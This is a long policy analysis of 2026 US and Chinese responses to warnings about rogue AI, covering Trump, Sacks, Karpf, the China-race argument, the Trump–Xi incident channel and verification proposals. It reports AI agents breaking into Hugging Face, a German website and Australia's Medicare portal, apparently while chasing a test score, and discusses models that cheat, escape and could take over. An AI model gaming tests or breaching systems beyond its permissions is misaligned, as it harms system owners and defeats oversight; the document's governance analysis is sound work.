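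He also wrote, according to The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026), that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He had some grounds for this, since in June his administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its strongest models without any new law. But a president can only act on what he knows, and OpenAI officials had kept quiet when their agents hijacked a German website.

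Trump had economic and political reasons to resist a slowdown. Building AI infrastructure accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, and stocks slipped that Monday at the prospect of less construction, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls concerns over rogue AI a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026). He told people not to "kill the Golden Goose". But many voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs, so Democrats saw an opportunity in the midterm elections.

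That day Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. A slowdown would reduce the need for Nvidia's chips, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's share sale has a similar reason to discount Huang's reassurance.

The administration's policy was milder than the posts. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to police themselves. The government thereby accepted that some policing was needed.

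### David Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI "czar", co-chairs the president's advisory council on science and technology. He objected mainly to the companies' motives. By Sunday 13 September he had replied to Amodei on X that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He argued that the companies set the pace of development, so they could slow down without the government's help.

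The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes more of Sacks's reply. He told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way "so you can form a cartel". He said METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he would regard it as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

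Sacks kept this up in the following days, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The Global Times cited Sacks to support its own charge of regulatory capture, although he advises a president determined to stay ahead of China.

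The suggestion about Coxon is the weakest of these. Solender reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left, shortly before a share sale that might have made it very valuable. He could still have planned his announcement with campaigners, but that would not make him insincere or wrong.

Sacks has a better case about METR. Two other researchers who spoke out that week had recently joined it, and one of them, Joe Benton, used to lead a safety research team at Anthropic. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but people who have worked together may still go easy on one another. This is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but not to do without them.

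His advice to slow down voluntarily is hard to follow. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic later did for six weeks, falls behind its rivals. A joint slowdown might need the antitrust exemption that Sacks dismisses. If he thinks such an agreement is already legal, the government could help by saying so.

Trump and Sacks also disagree about who would benefit from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the rules would make the leaders richer. Vice President JD Vance was closer to Sacks, saying that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Carney (2026) answers Trump's question in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a conservative newspaper column, where he argues that big business creates such regulations and so has no need to capture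 them afterwards.

Sacks repeated his charge after Amodei published more detailed proposals on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He thought the plan could not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

How much this matters depends on which models the law would cover. In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A small model that sorts a bank's invoices would fall far below that threshold. But someone has to decide which models might meet it, and a law that made every developer prove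 its model harmless would be expensive for startups, as Sacks fears.

VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Lawmakers who exempt small models may therefore miss some dangerous ones, but including them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Under liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes. A startup with a harmless product pays little, and there is no licence requirement that large companies could use to keep it out. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen liability over approval and that its strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026.

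The approach suits ordinary product faults but fits the September warnings poorly. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage in July, so a claim for damages would have been small, even though Amodei saw the attack as a sign of something far worse. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

### Dave Karpf on who should set the limits

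Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising the manifestos of technology executives, shares Sacks's suspicion of the plan but wants more government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he calls an unregulated race for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts commercial ambitions first, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf's main complaint is that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, through measures that suit Anthropic and that it could revise when they became inconvenient.

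Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

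Karpf is slightly unfair to the September essay, because Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. He was more explicit in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A legal mandate would address the point about banks. It wouldn't solve the pay problem, since governments can't match AI companies' salaries either, but a government evaluator would keep its right of access when individual staff left for the industry.

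Karpf's other objection still applies. He thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules, however good its intentions, and in October Anthropic was offering lawmakers a bill it had drafted. He would prefer existing regulators to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the commission could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Karpf and Sacks both distrust METR and favour liability, but they disagree in principle about the White House accord, because Sacks wants to leave safety to the developers and Karpf expects that to fail.

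### Doubts about extinction

Most of these arguments would apply to almost any danger. Trump did deny that AI could destroy humanity, but he gave no reasons. A senior House Democrat at least explained why the warnings were unpersuasive. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

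That is a sensible rule of thumb for a politician who can't check the technical claims, because most predictions of doom have been wrong. It works less well against Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone with that estimate may well expect humanity to survive. A patient would not dismiss a surgeon's warning that an operation had a 10 per cent chance of killing them just because they would probably live.

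Research on loss of control offers better grounds for doubt, because many of the warning signs come from artificial tests. Agents have also done far less than the warnings describe. The July agents were apparently trying to improve a test score. To kill everyone, a system would need to acquire the physical means, operate for long enough without being stopped, and have some goal that the deaths served. Coxon's posts explained these steps only in general terms.

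The best reply is that evidence from current models can't settle the question. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, researchers would see roughly what they see now: models that cheat and sometimes break out, but can't do much afterwards. This makes the claim hard to refute, which is a weakness, and so figures such as Hubinger's deserve little confidence. But calling the warnings a hoax is a much stronger claim than calling them unproven, and there is less evidence for it.

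A critic could reject every estimate of extinction risk and still want companies to slow down to prevent a swarm of agents from taking over the internet, which was Amodei's more immediate fear.

### The argument that China would win

Trump's argument about China was probably the most influential American objection. Johnson and Vance made versions of it too, and it gave Republicans who accepted some danger a reason not to slow down. In full, it goes roughly like this:

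1. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will not.
2. The Chinese companies will therefore take the lead.
3. Whoever leads in AI gains lasting power over everyone else.
4. The leader will keep control of the AI it builds.

If all four are true, an American slowdown would hand lasting power to China.

The evidence for the first step is good. Beijing had rejected the slowdown, and Huawei's chairman had suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Coxon only hoped that Chinese researchers would reach the same conclusion as he had, which would make "mutual slowing" easy. But the first step is still a prediction about what China would do if the United States made a serious offer, which it had not done by mid-September.

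The second step depends on how much the Americans slow down. If they are three months ahead and drop to half their usual speed while Chinese companies work at the old American pace, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close after six months. A slowdown shorter than the lead would leave the Americans in front, which is why Amodei proposed that limit. But even his version would use up some or all of the lead Trump wanted to keep.

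Chinese companies might also slow down without meaning to. They partly follow American developers, and distillation requires a stronger American model to copy. If Anthropic and OpenAI released fewer strong models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Moonshot's progress in the autumn suggests that this would not stop them, but it could make them slower than the argument assumes.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

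Leavy says Trump is only half right that America is winning, because China is already ahead in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are building on Chinese AI. His worry that Amodei's plan leaves little room for American open models is reasonable, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. But China got ahead while American companies were racing at full speed, largely because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to keep their best models closed, so racing faster with closed models would not win back those users.

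It is also odd to call the plan a gift to China when Chinese state media called it a plan to contain China. Each side was looking at a different part of the plan. A slowdown would help Chinese companies catch up, while tighter chip controls would hold them back. Leavy and Trump would need to show that the slowdown would help those companies more than the controls would hurt them, and neither tried to.

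Bauschard's essay of 13 September is most useful on the third step, where he objects that "China has the lead" conveys very little. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He cares about differences that change what one country can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect, counter or recover from.

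He also asks whether a lead would last. The best Chinese models reach the American level within two to four months, by the usual estimates. If catching up is that quick, any Chinese lead might be short too. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by the estimates Bauschard uses, though counts vary and don't account for the size of each centre.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing, until the leader was ahead in everything. "Whoever wins AI wins" might then be literally true. But this is the process Amodei fears will outrun people's ability to control the systems, so it makes the fourth step much less likely. Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond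 our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Bauschard finds this contradiction in Amodei's own essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats it as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he writes about China. He could answer that he mentions both possibilities, since he says China might lose control of AI or dominate the democracies. Trump can't make the same defence. He said winning would help the United States deal with the risks, but OpenAI was already ahead of its Chinese rivals when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

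The argument is most convincing for AI that is powerful enough to matter in a war but still does what its owner wants. A lead in such systems would be valuable, as a lead in submarines or aircraft is, and a government could reasonably refuse to give it up for nothing. The argument is much less convincing for superintelligence, where the potential gain is greatest but the winner may not be able to keep it. Even there, supporters of the race have a good reply: if the Americans slow down alone and a careless Chinese company carries on, everyone still faces the danger, from a system that Americans have less chance of making safe.

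Bauschard adds that racing could itself cause a war. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Beijing has little reason to take such a risk while Chinese models are only a few months behind, but it would have more if the chip controls worked as well as Amodei hopes and the American lead grew to several years.

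## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in September and November 2026

On 16 September, two days after President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to raising "shared risks" from AI with China in talks that weekend. By the end of the month, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but neither agreement requires anyone to slow AI development.

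### How the talks restarted

American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI risks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters story that the two sides would meet, before Xi's visit to Washington, to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over AI.

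According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and some commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that talks about safety could become a way of containing China.

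That could happen if the two governments agreed that models above a certain level of hacking ability were too dangerous to publish. The rule would mainly restrict companies that release open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Zhipu. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, and Washington treats distillation as part of that issue. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the Americans cared more about dangerous models or about intellectual property.

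The main preparatory meeting took place in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

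The AI talks were part of a round of trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive. Leaving chips off the agenda partly separated the talks from trade, as Thorbecke had asked. But the same delegations were negotiating tariffs that weekend, and a Treasury secretary is an odd choice to lead talks on escaping AI agents. He can promise that the United States will pass on a warning, but he relies on other people to detect the danger.

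### The two results of the September summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and said that AI must stay under human control. The remark about guarding against each other sounds like a complaint about export controls, even though the negotiators had kept these out of the AI talks.

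Both governments then published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and from the statement of China's State Council. They are nearly identical, with a few differences in wording:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
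| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and now uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government went on writing "AI". The new name is confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. Read literally, the American text sets up a channel that nobody can use yet. The practical difference is probably small, since Trump applies the word to all AI, but it does not help that the two governments have different names for what they have promised to report.

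The word "next" implies that the Manhattan talks counted as the first exchange. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes them as the first AI dialogue, and notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

The quoted passages do not limit what models may be able to do or provide for inspections. They also do not define an incident, or specify how quickly a government should report one or when the channel will open. The two sides were much more precise on other subjects. For example, the White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

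According to the story, the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. But the two armed forces were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, and Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make the stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair case for modest agreements, since working-level officials can still reach each other when their leaders have fallen out, if they have actually been meeting regularly.

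On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That fits TC260's principle of putting AI development first and suggests that Beijing did not see the talks as a step towards a slowdown.

### The Shenzhen meeting in November

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a New York speech on 10 November, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These exchanges would go further than the September texts, because they concern what developers do before anything has gone wrong.

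Six days later the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei had asked for almost exactly this in September. The administration had therefore adopted the part of his plan that held China back but rejected the part that would have slowed American companies.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders. The meeting was friendly, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi did not say in Shenzhen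 how he would put this into practice, so the two men may differ less than it sounds.

The Chinese account of the meeting covers Xi's views on AI in one sentence. In the English version, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen coordination, "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. In the Chinese text, published by Xinhua, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The Chinese drafters kept Trump's term in his remarks but used the ordinary term for AI in Xi's.

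BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is doubtful, since the Chinese account mentions no such agreement and Trump was arguing against global rules that same day. BigGo Finance may have been referring to an understanding on military AI, which Bessent made public the next day.

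Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. He also said competition would not affect the agreement. But in the same interview he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead.

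The understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. The new version appears to cover far more kinds of military action, but it is much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute is at least formally involved in the decision. Foreign observers also can't tell from an air strike whether a person or a program chose the target.

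It also deals with a different danger from the one in the September warnings, which concerned agents that ignore their instructions. Two presidents can promise that no general will hand a major decision to a machine, but they can't promise that agents will follow instructions unless developers first learn to control them reliably.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue or said that the channel was working. They may have held a round privately, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The next obvious opportunity to talk was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

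### Whether the incident channel would work

Bessent said either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

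Thorbecke had two objections to relying on it. The first was that such lines had failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, American officials spent hours unable to reach senior people in Beijing.

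The equipment worked in 2023, but China refused to talk, partly as a protest. This is less of a problem for an AI alert, because a warning can help even if the recipient is too angry to reply. For example, a message that an agent is attacking a particular kind of server is useful to anyone who reads it. The balloon affair is stronger evidence against using the channel to negotiate during a crisis, because negotiation requires both sides to take part.

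Other lines have worked better. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1988 the two countries opened risk reduction centres, which were staffed around the clock and exchanged routine notices, such as those for missile tests. Because they exchanged messages regularly, both sides knew that the line worked and who was at the other end.

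*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar point. If the two governments don't use the AI channel until there is a disaster, the first message might reach an official who has never seen one and doesn't know whether to believe it. They could avoid this by first using the channel to report minor incidents, or even ones that companies have already published.

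Thorbecke's second objection is that a report comes only after the harm. This is partly true of any alarm, but a fire alarm is still worth having because fires spread. A swarm of agents that kept taking over new machines would also spread, and a warning within hours could save many of those machines. But an alert would be nearly useless against an attack that was over in minutes, and it would not make any model safer. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods is a better answer to this objection than the channel is.

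Neither objection deals with what may be the hardest part, getting the sender to report anything. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Governments responded that year with a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The United States and China both belong to it. But many AI incidents, unlike a radiation leak, would leave nothing that a foreign government could detect. The first to know are usually employees of a private company, who may have good commercial reasons to stay silent.

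### The Medicare breach as a test case

A case that became public during Xi's visit shows how much could go wrong before a warning is sent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

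The channel did not exist in June. What follows is reasoning about how it might have handled the breach, not reporting of anything that either government did. For a warning to reach Beijing, four things would have had to happen:

1. OpenAI notices the breach and understands that its own agent was responsible.
2. OpenAI tells the US government.
3. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report to China.
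4. The Chinese official who receives the message passes it on to people who can use it.

The second step looks weak, because without a federal AI law OpenAI could largely decide whom to tell in Washington. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a catastrophic risk, so an intrusion with minor effects would probably not qualify.

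The third step would probably have failed even if the second had worked. Bessent spoke of serious incidents, and Sedensky of threats to national security. Washington would find it hard to describe a minor breach in Australia as either, and the breach affected no Chinese system. An American official would also want to tell Australia, a close ally, before telling China. Australia, the country that most needed to know, has no part in the channel.

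So the breach would most likely have gone unreported. If every step had worked, and OpenAI had taken the 15 days that California allows, the news could have reached Beijing in late June or July. Without the channel, China could read about it when it became public in late September.

The Medicare breach was small, but a month later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far more serious. Small incidents are often the best warning of large ones, which is why airlines report near misses as well as crashes. A channel reserved for serious incidents would exclude much of the evidence that could help engineers in both countries prevent them.

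If the agent had got into a Chinese health database, Beijing might have known about the intrusion before Washington did, because rules in force since November 2025 give network operators in China only hours to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities. Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American servers. Chen Yixin's ministry, which already regarded American models as a cyber threat, could easily have concluded that the US government was behind it.

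Bessent wanted to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, and here the channel could be very valuable. But Beijing would start the conversation, by asking whether the attack was deliberate. Washington would then have to get a reliable answer from OpenAI within hours and persuade China to believe it. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as voluntary alerts, and each government would need the power to demand quick answers from its own companies. China has that power more clearly than the United States does.

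Chinese open-weight models would raise another problem. If someone in Brazil downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 and it broke into an American hospital's computers, Moonshot might never find out, and it is unclear whether China would still be responsible for reporting the incident.

### Proposals for going further

Several writers have suggested what the two countries should do beyond the September agreements, or questioned whether they can do anything more. Their ideas differ most in how much each side would have to give up. Verification matters more as the sacrifice grows, because a country that slows down while its rival secretly continues loses far more than one that takes part in unproductive talks.

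Fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, expected little from the summit. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), published three days before the presidents met, Kevin Allison predicted "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best. He thought the two sides defined risk too differently to agree on more, because Beijing cares above all about protecting the Party. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel, which was at the top of the range he predicted.

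Another of the fellows, Elly Rostoum, doubted that the two countries would cooperate on cybersecurity. She recalled that they had made a deal in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and said that if it ever had any teeth, they were "pretty much gone now". Hacking is easy to deny, and that deal relied on each government to judge whether the other was keeping its word. An AI agreement without inspections would have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form, because a country can find traces of hacking in its own networks but not of a training run in the other country's data centre.

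Emily Otto, the most hopeful of the CEPA fellows, thinks the common ground between the United States and China is the control problem, because either country would frantically try to stop a self-improving system that had misunderstood its instructions. She wants the United States to lead by example, forbidding its companies to fully automate their research and requiring them to train and test advanced AI on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet.

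The United States could carry out Otto's proposal alone, so it does not depend on verifying anything in China, though American inspectors would still have to check American companies. An effective air gap would have made July's break-ins much harder, whatever China did. The usual objection about the race with China applies more strongly to the ban on full automation, although a company could automate most of its research and still comply.

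In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) assume that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still have plenty to talk about. Julian Gewirtz worked on China policy in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan is at the Carnegie Endowment. Their approach has an advantage over a pact because neither side has to stop anything, so there is little to cheat on and being deceived would do little harm. The risk is that officials talk for years while the systems they are discussing become much more dangerous.

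Thorbecke's preferred route, direct exchange between companies and researchers, also requires no restraint. Unlike talks between governments, it partly solves the problem of verification, because a laboratory in California can repeat a Shanghai laboratory's tests of an open-weight model. This does not work for closed models, and it cannot show what a company has left out. American and Chinese researchers could still agree on which results count as dangerous, which would be useful if their governments ever wanted a stricter agreement.

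Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, goes much further in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (*Fortune*, 2026), arguing that a pact can work without trust if it is limited to catastrophes that neither side wants. She would have the two countries agree on warning signs in advance rather than negotiate a general speed limit. The signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before any model reached that capability.

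Her proposal improves on Amodei's second step in one respect, because it ties the slowdown to what is happening inside the models instead of to the size of the American lead. That might make it more acceptable to Beijing. Whoever is ahead would normally reach a warning sign first and have to slow down first, so Chinese companies could catch up to the same point before the rule affected them. For the same reason, Trump would probably like it even less than Amodei's plan.

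Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes strategic sense. She draws on her years of international work against money laundering, where she chaired a risk group of the Financial Action Task Force. The task force's members assess one another's controls and publicly list countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with those countries.

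That system shows that countries can accept scrutiny from rivals, but AI would be harder to police because a model can be trained in one building, whereas money passes through banks that keep records, often in several countries. Of Wagman's warning signs, outsiders have the best chance of noticing a jump in computing power, because large data centres need a lot of electricity and chips. They have almost no chance of seeing how much of a company's research is done by AI. She thinks evaluators like those in Amodei's plan could do part of the technical work, but recognises that they would not settle how Washington and Beijing check on each other. Each government would have to admit people the other trusts, and China has not proposed putting evaluators inside companies even for its own purposes.

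The remaining proposal concentrates on getting China to agree. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in *Lawfare*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to secure a deal that slows both countries. Throttling presumably means cutting off things Chinese AI depends on, above all chips.

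Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, China would face export controls whether or not it slowed down. A threat gives China a reason to agree only if Washington is willing to hold back once China does. In the autumn, the Trump administration kept the controls out of the AI talks rather than using them as a threat of this kind. It then tightened them in November, apparently without asking China for anything on AI safety.

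The threat may also be weaker than it looks. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own. He thought Chinese chips were many years behind. If he is right, a complete cut-off would hurt China, but the low orders suggest that Beijing is prepared to accept some of that harm to become independent. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, as it had the year before in response to American tariffs.

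Throttling would let Washington punish cheating but not detect it, and the deal would be worth little to China if Washington could punish it on suspicion alone. In a mutual slowdown, China would also need evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down, which throttling would not provide. In December 2026, no law let the US government collect that evidence even for its own use.
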